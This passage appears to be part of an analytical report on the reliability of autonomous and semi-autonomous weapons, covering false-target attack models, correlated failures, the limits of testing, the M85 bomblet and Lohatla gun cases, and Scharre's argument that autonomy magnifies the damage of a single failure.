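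The area searched matters as much as the rate, because the formula uses only their product. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target, while the Israeli Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. Even if both had the same seeker and software, Harpy would be more likely to attack something by mistake. In an invented example with a rate of 0.01 per square kilometre, a seeker that covers 1.5 square kilometres has a 1.5 percent chance of a false attack, and one that covers 50 square kilometres has a 39 percent chance.

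### The best threshold for a single shot

Loosening the threshold of a single-shot weapon raises *P* but also *a*. Kish and colleagues calculated the effect for a munition with one real target and an average of 25 non-targets along its path, and with *c* = 100. The bottom two rows give their results, and the top row applies their formulas to a looser threshold.

| Chance of recognizing the target on meeting it | Attacks the target | Attacks a non-target | Attacks nothing |
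|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 77% | Under 1% |
| 72% | 53% | 32% | 15% |
| 56% | 48% | 20% | 32% |

The loosest threshold is the worst for both the attacker and bystanders, because the munition usually wastes its warhead before it reaches the target. A threshold at which the munition recognizes 72 percent of targets gives the best chance of hitting the real one. The bottom row shows the best result if the mission planner allows at most a 20 percent chance of a false attack. That limit reduces false attacks by more than a third and successful ones by only about a tenth, which seems a good trade-off.

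The best threshold is stricter when there are more real targets, because the munition can miss one and still find another. In another example, the munition would pass five targets and 50 non-targets on average. At the best threshold, it recognizes only 51 percent of targets, and it attacks a target in 79 percent of flights and a non-target in 16 percent.

Kish and colleagues also let the threshold change during the flight. Without a limit on false attacks, the best plan is to accept weaker evidence as the flight goes on, a tactic they call "go for broke". This is because their objective gives no value to a munition left unused at the end of the flight and penalizes a wrong attack only by the lost chance of a right one. In their example with one target, varying the threshold improved the chance of hitting the target by at most 3.4 percent over the best constant threshold. A commander who cares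 about bystanders has little reason to accept a weapon that attacks on weaker evidence later in the flight for such a small gain.

### What the model assumes

The 39 and 71 percent are only as good as the assumptions behind them:

- **Non-targets are scattered at random, at a constant average density.** Real vehicles gather on roads and in car parks. For the same average number, clustering means that more flights meet no non-targets at all and others meet many.
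- **The target is equally likely to be anywhere in the area.** If the commander has a good idea of where it is, the munition can search there first and is less likely to waste its warhead on the way.
- **The munition covers the whole area once, and its first attack ends the search.** A drone with several missiles could make more than one false attack. In the example with no target it would make 0.5 per mission on average, if it never ran out of missiles.
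- **Recognition is equally good everywhere.** The errors of real recognizers vary with background and viewing angle, and an enemy can exploit this.

The false-target attack rate also depends on where the weapon is used. Jacques notes that it would be much lower for a munition looking for a Scud launcher in the desert than for one looking for a command van near a motorway junction. Flight tests can measure how often a seeker mistakes a bus for a launcher, but the density of buses depends on where the commander sends the munition. Jacques therefore recommends repeating the calculation with a range of rates. A single figure from the manufacturer would be of little use to a commander without a description of the terrain and traffic.

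Jacques's definition of a false attack also differs from the directive's definition of an unintended engagement. He does not count an attack as false if the munition mistakes one type of valid target for another. Under the directive, however, hitting a tank would be an unintended engagement if the commander had ordered attacks only on missile launchers.

### When two checks fail together

Many weapons have a second check, such as a person who reviews the machine's targets. Suppose the machine wrongly declares 1 percent of non-targets to be targets, and the person misses 10 percent of errors in general. If the person's mistakes are independent of the machine's, the share of non-targets that get past both is 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

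But the machine's errors are not a random sample. Many are hard cases, such as a lorry half hidden under trees, and what is hard for the machine may be hard for the person looking at the same picture. If the person misses 60 percent of these cases, 0.6 percent of non-targets get through. Out of 10,000 non-targets, that is 60 wrong approvals instead of 10. The correct calculation multiplies the machine's error rate by the person's miss rate *on the machine's errors*:

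P(both wrong) = P(machine wrong) × P(person misses it | machine wrong)

Testing the person on a set of ordinary mistakes gives the wrong number for this formula. Medicine has the same problem. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) modelled people who examine X-ray films for cancer with a computer's help, focusing on the correlation between human and machine failures. The computer's advice can also change how people err. Alberdi et al. (2009) review several mechanisms for this and warn that the usual remedies, training and new procedures, do not address all of them. A person's error rate when working alone therefore does not reliably predict how many of the machine's errors that person will catch.

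Two machines can also tend to make the same mistakes even if they share no fault. Jacques gives an example with three types of non-target. A munition mistakes 5 percent of the first type for targets, 10 percent of the second and 20 percent of the third. These types make up 60, 10 and 30 percent of the non-targets, so the average error rate is 10 percent. Once one munition has mistaken an object for a target, that object is more likely than before to belong to the third type. The chance that a second munition makes the same mistake is therefore 14.5 percent, compared with 9.5 percent if the first munition got the object right.

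This matters for designs in which a second munition must confirm each target before an attack. If the area contained only the buses and lorries from the earlier example, confirmation would reduce the chance of a false attack from 39 percent to about 0.9 percent, provided the two munitions erred independently on each vehicle. If the second munition repeated half of the first one's errors, the chance would fall only to 22 percent.

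Jacques estimated the benefit of having a second munition confirm a target, assuming that the munitions' errors are independent. With a false-target attack rate of 0.05 and a warhead that destroys its target half the time, confirmation raised the chance of mission success from 14 to 38 percent. With a rate of 0.005 and a more lethal warhead, it lowered the chance from 72 to 70 percent, because the second munition sometimes failed to confirm a real target. The large gain in the first case is probably too optimistic, since Jacques expects munitions on the same path to make similar mistakes. He suggests sending them along separate paths or from different directions, which would make their errors less alike but not independent.

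Using different software does not guarantee independent failures either. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran them on a million inputs. The versions were very reliable individually, but several failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. The experiment tested conventional programs, but there is no obvious reason why recognizers trained on similar images would fail more independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for extremely low failure rates.

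### One cause, many errors

A common-cause failure can affect a whole fleet in the same way. Suppose an army flies 100 drones a day, and each has a 1 percent chance of making a wrong attack that day. The average is one wrong attack a day whether or not the errors share a cause, but a shared cause can concentrate them on fewer days.

| Cause of the errors | Average per day | Days with at least one | Days when all 100 err |
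|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each drone | 1 | 63% | Practically none |
| Half separate, half shared | 1 | 40% | 0.5% |
| Entirely shared | 1 | 1% | 1% |

In the bottom row, a condition that makes every drone err, such as a certain kind of fog, occurs on one day in 100. The army would usually go for months without an error and then make 100 in a day. Its long-run error rate per drone would be the same as in the top row, so estimates for a fleet should include both the average and the chance of many wrong attacks in one day.

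To judge how much of the risk is shared, an analyst can start with what the weapons have in common. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks for components with a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Drones of one model often share all four, as well as their software.

The nuclear industry has also measured how often such failures occur. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the alpha factor, which is the share of failure events that disable a given number of components at once. For pairs of one kind of motor-driven pump, about 1.1 percent of failure events disabled both pumps. Among failures caused by environmental conditions, such as extreme temperatures, the share was 3.5 percent.

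Two pumps fail together much more often if even 1 percent of failures disable both. If each pump fails once in 1,000 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail about once in a million attempts. But one or the other fails about twice in 1,000 attempts, so if 1 percent of those failures disable both, the pair fails about 20 times in a million.

These numbers can't be applied directly to weapons. Identical recognizers make the same error on the same image, so the shared part of their errors is probably much larger than it is for pumps, where a worn bearing in one doesn't wear out the bearing in another. Ma and colleagues report that work on estimating common-cause failures in digital control systems at nuclear plants is still under way. Until comparable evidence exists for a weapon's software, multiplying small probabilities as if they were independent is less safe than calculating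 the risk for several degrees of dependence, including the case in which every copy fails together.

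## What testing can and cannot show

The error rates in any estimate of wrong engagements have to come from somewhere, and before a war they come mostly from tests. Engineers and armed forces distinguish four activities:

- **Verification** is checking that a weapon meets its specification.
- **Validation** is checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it.
- **Developmental testing** takes place while the design can still change. Engineers try out parts and prototypes, usually under controlled conditions, to find faults.
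- **Operational testing** comes later, when ordinary crews use the weapon on realistic missions.

The loitering munition that destroyed a drilling rig would have passed verification, because the rig met every target criterion in the specification. Validation might have exposed the problem, but only if the testers had thought to include a drilling rig.

### What the Pentagon requires

Section 3 of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets testing requirements for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the military buys it. Each weapon must undergo verification and validation of its hardware and software, repeated cybersecurity tests, and realistic developmental and operational testing that includes a search for unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon contains AI, testers must also confirm that the AI is as robust as its design requires and that engineers can quickly reprogram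 it on new data.

After the first operational tests, the military has to keep collecting data, check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, and look for new operating states. An operating state is the system's status at a given moment, such as Patriot in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. At the direction of the Pentagon's operational test office, testers examine how the weapon behaves in each new or revised state. If an update changes how the weapon can move from one state to another, testers may have to repeat operational testing on the whole system.

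The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is a good reason to test these transitions, since moving the launchers from standby to ready caused a launch. The rule might not have prevented it, though, because the directive ties retesting mainly to changes in the system or its environment, and commanders had changed a procedure.

Testing every state is rarely possible. A weapon with ten two-position settings has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 10,240 ways to change a single setting, not counting variations in weather or targets.

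The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated, but gives no figure for how reliable it must be. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and the chief digital and AI officer responsible for guidance on testing AI. The choice of threshold determines how much testing a weapon needs.

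### How many trials it takes

Suppose a weapon has the same probability *p* of a wrong attack in every trial, and the trials are independent. The number of failure-free trials needed to show that *p* is below some limit follows in four steps:

1. The chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − *p*.
2. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
3. To have confidence *C*, testers want a weapon that is only as good as the limit to pass no more than 1 − *C* of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*.
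4. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives ***n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)**.

| Limit on the failure probability | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.6 million |

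To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below *p*, testers need about 3 divided by *p* trials without a failure. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 2,995 trials. If the weapon fails once, they need about 4,740.

A confidence of 95 percent means that a weapon at the limit, one error in 1,000 trials, would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. It does not mean that a weapon that passes is 95 percent likely to be good enough. A weapon that errs half as often, once in 2,000 trials, would still have only a 22 percent chance of passing, so a weapon has to be much better than the limit to have a reasonable chance.

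If each trial used up a $1 million missile, 2,995 trials would cost about $3 billion. Testers can run many more trials by flying a drone's sensor and software over traffic without a warhead. But 3,000 passes over the same ten buses are not 3,000 independent trials, because the software may make the same decision about each bus every time.

Error rates as low as one in a million matter even for fairly small fleets. A fleet that flies 500 missions a year and encounters 200 non-targets on each will encounter 100,000 a year. To keep wrong attacks down to one every ten years on average, the error rate per object has to be one in a million. Demonstrating that rate would take 3 million objects without an error, or 30 years of the fleet's normal flying.

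### Why very low rates are out of reach

Aviation engineers have long faced the same problem. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), the best-known requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. The paper cites an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

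In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years.

Engineers use formulas called reliability growth models to estimate a program's eventual reliability from how quickly it improves as developers fix faults. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli used, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after one bug was removed and on 0.08 percent after six were removed. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

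Testing improves reliability more and more slowly because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

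A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. Confidence in the repaired version must therefore come partly from a new period without failures. If developers retrain a weapon's recognizer every month, no single version builds up a long record, and the records of earlier versions count toward the current one only if the developers can show that the changes do not affect the weapon's safety.

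Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a failure-free test says about the future. If an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is:

***t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)**

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a 10 percent chance of running another 9,000. Only good evidence from outside the test can justify more confidence.

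Butler and Finelli found that testing can still be feasible for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than in normal use. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to their standard would take an average of 16 days. A battery that makes a launch decision a few times in a war is closer to this case than a drone recognizer that processes several images a second.

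Military requirements are also often lower than civil ones. Littlewood and Strigini observe that armed forces weigh accidents against the danger from the enemy, and that the most sophisticated weapons are rarely the simplest. If a weapon has to be right 999 times in 1,000, a feasible number of trials may be enough to show that it is. The calculations show that a few hundred trials cannot support a manufacturer's claim of one error in a billion.

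### A tested weapon in a real war

The formula also applies only if the trials resemble combat. The M85, an Israeli bomblet, is a well-documented case in which they did not. An artillery shell releases 49 of these bomblets over the target, and each should explode on impact. If the impact fuze fails, a self-destruct mechanism should set off the bomblet after a delay. The M85 does not select targets, and a dud (an unexploded bomblet) is not an unintended engagement, but the case is relevant because researchers could compare the bomblet's failure rate in tests with its failure rate in a war.

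*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) identified 19 sites in southern Lebanon where M85s had landed during Israel's shelling in 2006. It studied six of them in detail, using the traces each strike had left. A specially trained team also cleared four of the six, both on the surface and underground.

| Source of the figure | Share of bomblets that failed |
|---|---|
| Figure British commanders assumed in Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% |
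| Norwegian tests, 2006, average | 1.11% |
| Norwegian tests, 2006, strongest charge | 1.47% |
| Trial in Norway cited by the British, 2005 | 2.3% |
| Three sites in Lebanon | At least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

At the other three sites, there was not enough evidence for a firm figure, but the failure rate was clearly well above 1 percent. One site had at least 20 duds in an area 50 metres square. At a failure rate of 1 percent, that many duds would have required about 40 shells to hit the same spot, which would have left obvious traces.

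King and colleagues acknowledge that their sample omits strikes that left no duds, because clearance teams reported sites where they had found them. With a failure rate of 1 percent and independent failures, about 61 percent of shells would leave no duds. The rest would leave 1.3 on average, or 2.6 percent of their bomblets. Selection alone could therefore make a rate of 1 percent look like 2.6 percent, but not 10 percent. It could explain more of the gap if most duds came from a few bad shells. The study is thus better evidence that the rate reached about 10 percent in several places than that it averaged 10 percent across Lebanon, and King and colleagues did not claim a national average.

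The researchers also left out shells that had opened too near the ground or not at all, which lowered the figures. Those shells accounted for 43 duds at one site.

They suggest several reasons why tests gave better results:

- **Ground.** Hard ground at test ranges helps the impact fuze. In the Norwegian tests, the self-destruct mechanism prevented only 26 duds, so the tests said little about how it would perform when the impact fuze often failed.
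- **Guns.** A stronger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, which puts more stress on the bomblets. Norway's guns could not use the strongest charge available to longer-barrelled Israeli guns.
- **Age.** The bomblets found in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were older than the ones tested in Norway.
- **Trees.** Many bomblets caught in Lebanon's olive trees. Norwegian testers had planted spruces on the range in 1999, but no bomblets caught in them.

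Conditions in Lebanon were otherwise favourable, with well-kept ammunition, professional crews and mostly hard ground, and nobody was trying to make the bomblets fail. Weapons that recognize targets also have to cope with conditions that differ from their training data and with an enemy who wants them to err, so there is little reason to expect a smaller gap between their performance in tests and in combat.

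A misleading test result can increase harm. Human Rights Watch, in a report cited by King and colleagues, said the promise of a low failure rate had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into using the M85 less carefully.

Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and opposes cluster munitions, republished the study unchanged after Lithuania left the treaty that bans these weapons, citing better safety mechanisms. The accompanying *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) rejects the claim that any bomblet can achieve a 1 percent failure rate in combat, but offers no new field measurements.

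### Simulation and proof

Simulation makes it possible to run millions of trials. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after about 20 years and agreed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. The main doubt then is whether testers can trust both the program that generates the situations and the "oracle", the program or person that decides whether each response was right.

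Even a small doubt about the simulator can outweigh a huge number of trials. Suppose 3 million simulated trials without an error support an error rate below one in a million. If there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator leaves out something that makes the weapon err once in 1,000 trials, that possibility adds 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the expected error rate. This is ten times the rate that the simulation seemed to establish. More simulated trials won't reduce it, but comparing the simulator with live tests might.

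The false missile track in the F/A-18 case came from interference between radars, so a simulator that modelled one battery at a time could not have produced it. Simulation is most useful for exploring combinations of known conditions and for checking that an update has not broken something that used to work. The Department of Defense wants testers to use automated tools for checks after updates whenever feasible.

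A formal proof can cover every possible input. Engineers describe the software and a required property mathematically, then prove that the software always has that property. For example, they might prove that a drone never releases a weapon when its calculated position is outside an approved square.

The proof covers only the position the drone calculates, so a spoofed drone can attack outside the square without violating the proof. Littlewood and Strigini argued more generally in 1993 that a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Proofs can also contain mistakes. In 2011 the two researchers reported that the tools had improved but that nobody was collecting evidence of how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

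Target recognition is much harder to prove correct than the simple software around it, such as the code that enforces time limits or cancels an attack. This is because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a bus. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it.

### Fielding a few weapons first

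An armed force can also learn about a weapon by deploying a few copies before the rest. If the first 300 missions produce no wrong attacks, the formula gives 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent per mission. This is useful evidence from real conditions, but at a rate that low, a fleet could still make up to 100 wrong attacks over its next 10,000 missions.

Staged fielding assumes that later missions will resemble the early ones. But commanders may begin in open country and later send the weapon into towns, and by then an enemy will have had time to study it. Staged fielding also makes the people near the first missions part of the test. It limits how many of them a fault can hurt, which is a good reason to do it. Whoever approves the fielding still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

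Monitoring extends testing over a weapon's whole life. The Department of Defense requires it so that the military can notice when a change in the weapon or its environment calls for further testing. But monitoring depends on someone finding out about the errors. A single-use drone destroys itself in the attack, its log may contain a false position, and investigators may never visit the site. If they learn of only half the wrong attacks, the recorded error rate will be half the true rate.

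British forces fired about 103,000 M85 submunitions in Iraq in 2003. A military disposal expert remembered finding two to four duds per shell, which would be a failure rate of 4 to 8 percent. Nobody recorded the duds systematically, so the evidence remained anecdotal, and countries were still quoting failure rates below 1 percent when the war in Lebanon began in 2006.

Manufacturers may also point to their record with earlier weapons. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much such a record shows. If *n* products made by the same method all met their requirements, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet its requirements is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance that the next product falls short. The formula is generous because it assumes the new weapon is similar to the old ones. A company's experience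 with missiles that follow a radar beam is weak evidence that its first machine-learned target recognizer will meet its requirements.

Combining several kinds of evidence is better than relying on one. A proof might cover the limits on where a weapon may fire, while simulation covers common situations and live tests check the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini found that such combinations justify more confidence, but often still several orders of magnitude less than the most demanding requirements call for.

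### Rigour in place of a failure rate

Pentagon engineers assess hazards with MIL-STD-882E, a safety standard that Directive 3000.09 cites. They rate each possible mishap by its severity and probability, which together determine the level of risk. For example, a launcher that could fire during maintenance might be rated catastrophic but improbable.

For a mechanical part, engineers can often estimate the probability of failure from records of similar parts wearing out. Software faults are instead present from the start, and whether one causes a failure depends on the inputs. The standard therefore assigns software a level of rigour, which sets how much analysis and testing its developers must do. The level is higher if a mishap would be more severe or if the software has more control over the hazardous function. For example, code that can launch a missile by itself needs more analysis and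 testing than code that only advises a crew.

Requiring rigorous development is more honest than inventing a failure probability for software. Some respected engineers consider any such number for design faults a temptation to self-delusion, according to Littlewood and Strigini (2011). But rigour measures the work developers put in, not how often the software fails. Littlewood and Strigini criticize a similar approach in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, whose users still had not agreed on what following its recommended practices proves about a system. In their view, good practice is evidence that a program may contain no faults, but it does not establish a failure rate for a program that has them.

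Planners cannot use a program's level of rigour to calculate how many wrong attacks a fleet will make in a year, because one program at the highest level may fail a hundred times as often as another. They still need trials or field data.

Revision E still appears to be the current edition. AcqNotes, a defence procurement website, dates the latest text of Revision E to 27 September 2023, and a safety supplement from the Department of the Air Force (2026) still refers to that revision. According to 2024 slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association, a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. The Air Force was to prepare a Revision F if the reviewers approved.

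### Code written by AI

Developers increasingly use AI to write software, and the Pentagon has had rules for this since 8 September 2026. The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input", according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Developers remain accountable for the code, and a person must review and approve any change AI makes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software.

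The instruction also covers automated tests, according to MeriTalk. This is a sensible precaution because an AI model that misinterprets a requirement may write faulty code and then a test that the code passes. For example, a model could mix up feet and metres in both an altitude limit and the test of that limit. The code would pass, and the result would wrongly appear to confirm that the limit was correct.

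Human review may catch such mistakes, but AI can produce code much faster than people can read it carefully. After a failure, the records of models and versions should help investigators find other weapons with code from the same source.

Code review is less useful for a learned recognizer, because its weights contain no written criteria to check. Developers still depend on trials for that part of a weapon.

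## What makes one failure small or large

When a weapon starts attacking the wrong objects, the total harm is the number of wrong engagements before it stops, multiplied by the harm each one does.

### Calculating the harm

A faulty weapon stops when someone stops it or when it runs out of ammunition, whichever comes first. The number of wrong engagements, *N*, is therefore the smaller of two quantities:

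***N* = min(*M*, *r* × *t*)**

Here *M* is the number of engagements the remaining ammunition allows, *r* is the rate of engagements, and *t* is the time people need to notice the failure, decide what to do and stop the weapon.

Suppose a weapon engages one object every 5 seconds and has 20 rounds, one for each engagement. Its supervisor takes 40 seconds to notice that something is wrong and 10 to decide to stop it, and the stop command takes another 10 to work. The weapon makes 12 wrong engagements in those 60 seconds. If it has lost its link to the supervisor, it fires until it runs out of rounds and makes 20. If 50 weapons share the fault and meet the same conditions at the same time, they make 600 wrong engagements if their links work and 1,000 if they don't.

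Changing one number at a time shows what matters in each case:

| Change to the single weapon | Link working | Link lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 20 |
| Supervisor notices in 10 seconds instead of 40 | 6 | 20 |
| One engagement every 2.5 seconds | 20 | 20 |
| 40 rounds instead of 20 | 12 | 40 |
| 5 rounds instead of 20 | 5 | 5 |

A more alert supervisor helps only while the link works, whereas a smaller magazine helps in both cases.

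These are worst cases, because they assume every engagement after the first is also wrong. If each later one is wrong with probability *q*, the expected number of wrong engagements is 1 + *q*(*N* − 1). With *N* = 12 and *q* = 0.1, that is about two. The worst case also requires enough non-targets within the weapon's reach, and a drone that wrongly strikes a bus in empty desert may not find another non-target.

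Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the damage a weapon could do before anyone corrects it. This includes the weapon's geographic reach and the hazard of its task, since a 2,000-pound bomb does more harm than a taser. The harm per engagement can matter more than the number of engagements. USS Vincennes killed 290 people in one engagement, while 12 engagements that each destroyed a car with four people inside would kill 48.

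### The Lohatla accident

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla. The gun, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon, stood at the right-hand end of a line of eight firing at ground targets. It had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the other guns kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired along the line. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that the burst was 15 to 20 shots in under a second (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007).

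Other accounts of the burst differ. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that it lasted one-eighth of a second, but 15 shots in that time would be 7,200 a minute from a single barrel, well above even Phalanx's rate. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports eight shells in two seconds. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), published the day after the accident, described hundreds of shells and a gun that emptied its magazines, which is hard to reconcile with the minister's figures.

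If the minister's figures are right, nobody had time to intervene, and the gun did all this damage with a small part of its ammunition, since each magazine could hold 137 rounds. The same burst across open ground might have hurt nobody, but the guns stood only 20 metres apart for instruction, and the seven to the left had crews of four, or 28 people in all.

According to ITWeb, the defence force at first investigated whether a software glitch was responsible. Its board of inquiry instead found a mechanical failure. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. The police also blamed a mechanical error, and according to Engelbrecht, the investigators ruled out software and negligence.

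The gun's settings make this finding plausible. The crews had set all eight guns to manual mode, in which the crew aims the barrels and clamps them in place. A computer keeps the barrels within set boundaries only in electric mode. Nothing in the official account suggests that a computer chose where this gun fired, so Lohatla is poor evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

The published findings also do not explain why the clamp failed to hold the gun or what ended the burst. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the end-stops, which keep a gun from turning outside its permitted arc, were apparently missing, which he considered negligent. A ministry spokesman said the full report would probably stay unpublished, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). An opposition politician was still demanding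 its release when Lindiwe Sisulu later served as defence minister, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*. Without the full report, outsiders cannot check how the board ruled out software as a cause.

Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but according to Lekota, the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Ordinary use had not revealed the danger either. Two days before the accident, another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns without trouble. According to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly, the army stopped firing all its 35-millimetre guns until it knew the cause. Such an order can prevent further accidents after the first.

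### Scharre's argument about operational risk

In 2016 Scharre argued that an autonomous weapon carries more operational risk than an equivalent semi-autonomous one. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Any complex weapon will sometimes fail, whoever controls it.
2. The same fault can cause the same error again, both in one weapon and in its copies.
3. If a person has to approve each engagement, that person can notice an error and withhold the next approval.
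4. An autonomous weapon has no such break, so it can continue until a supervisor stops it or its ammunition runs out.
5. **Conclusion.** A failure of an autonomous weapon can do much more damage, and that damage could be catastrophic even if such weapons fail less often.

He illustrates this with four weapons that attack radars, two real and two hypothetical. All four might use the same seeker and have the same flaw, but they differ in how much can follow from one human decision.

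| Weapon | Most wrong attacks after one decision | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | 1 | Launch no more |
| Harpy loitering munition | 1 | Launch no more, but perhaps not recall those in the air |
| Semi-autonomous drone | 1 | Refuse the next target |
| Fully autonomous drone | One for every missile aboard | Nothing until the mission ends |

Scharre assigns Harpy a greater damage potential than HARM because it searches a wider area for longer. But each munition has a single warhead, so a longer search makes a wrong attack more likely without increasing the number of attacks one munition can make. The consequences are different if an operator launches 30 Harpys before discovering the flaw. Comparing the two drones is a better test of the argument, because they can carry the same missiles and search the same area.

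### Does the same failure repeat?

Some failures are more likely to recur than others. Scharre thinks the combination of events behind the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown was so rare that it probably would not have happened again. But he expects that the conditions behind the Tornado shootdown, a broad missile classification and a missing IFF reply, would have recurred with enough flights. Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, which supports his view.

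How large a failure becomes depends on how long its cause lasts. A gap in a recognizer's training data is present for every bus it processes, so *q* in the formula may be close to 1 on a road full of buses. A brief burst of radar interference may affect only one track. The premise is therefore strongest for software flaws, because developers copy them into every weapon of a type, and they can become a common-cause failure.

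### Do people notice, and can they act in time?

People may take a long time to understand a failure even when they know something is wrong. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre describes, operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open. A repair tag had hidden the first valve's indicator light, and the second valve's light had failed.

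This also weakens the case for semi-autonomous weapons. Suppose an operator approves a target every 30 seconds, but pictures of the results arrive ten minutes later. If the operator misses the fault, the weapon can make 20 wrong attacks before any picture reveals it. Requiring approval prevents repeated errors only if the operator can recognize a bad target beforehand or learns of the first error before approving the next one. Scharre accepts part of this. He assumes that operators have enough information to make a real decision, and he warns that uncritical trust would leave a person "in the loop" in name only.

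People can act within seconds when they are already watching and controlling the weapon. On 17 April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E was steering a bomb by video towards a suspected radar in Serbia. The picture became clearer 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer announced that he was ditching the bomb and steered it into an empty field.

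At Lohatla, by contrast, a trained crew stood beside the gun and could do nothing. Supervision may make no difference to *N* when a weapon can empty its magazine before people can react, as Phalanx can in about 20 seconds of continuous fire.

The size of a failure also depends on how people can stop the weapon. Crews of today's supervised weapons are usually aboard the same ship or on the same base, so they can physically disable the weapons. A remote supervisor has to rely on a communications link and software, and a single cyber intrusion could both cause the wrong engagements and block the stop command, however quickly the supervisor reacts.

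### People also make large and repeated errors

People were in charge during the worst incidents on record. A crew fired the missiles that destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, and operators had some control over both Patriot shootdowns. Scharre grants that people make mistakes, but argues that their mistakes vary. Thousands of copies of a program could all make the same error at once, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do.

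His reply works best for errors of individual judgement, and less well when people share the same training, displays or information. An Army investigation criticized the Patriot community's culture of "trusting the system without question", a habit common among crews. If a headquarters gives 20 pilots a map that labels a school as a barracks, all 20 may bomb it, even if they think very differently.

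Scharre also credits Patriot's operators with preventing mass friendly fire by quickly regaining control. This is plausible, but human control did not prevent the second shootdown ten days after the first. The standby order that commanders introduced between the two shootdowns contributed to the second.

Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion is about how bad a failure can be, but expected harm also depends on how often failures happen. Suppose an autonomous weapon makes 12 wrong engagements per failure, and a semi-autonomous one makes two before its operator intervenes. If each wrong engagement does the same harm, the autonomous weapon has the lower expected harm only if it fails less than one-sixth as often.

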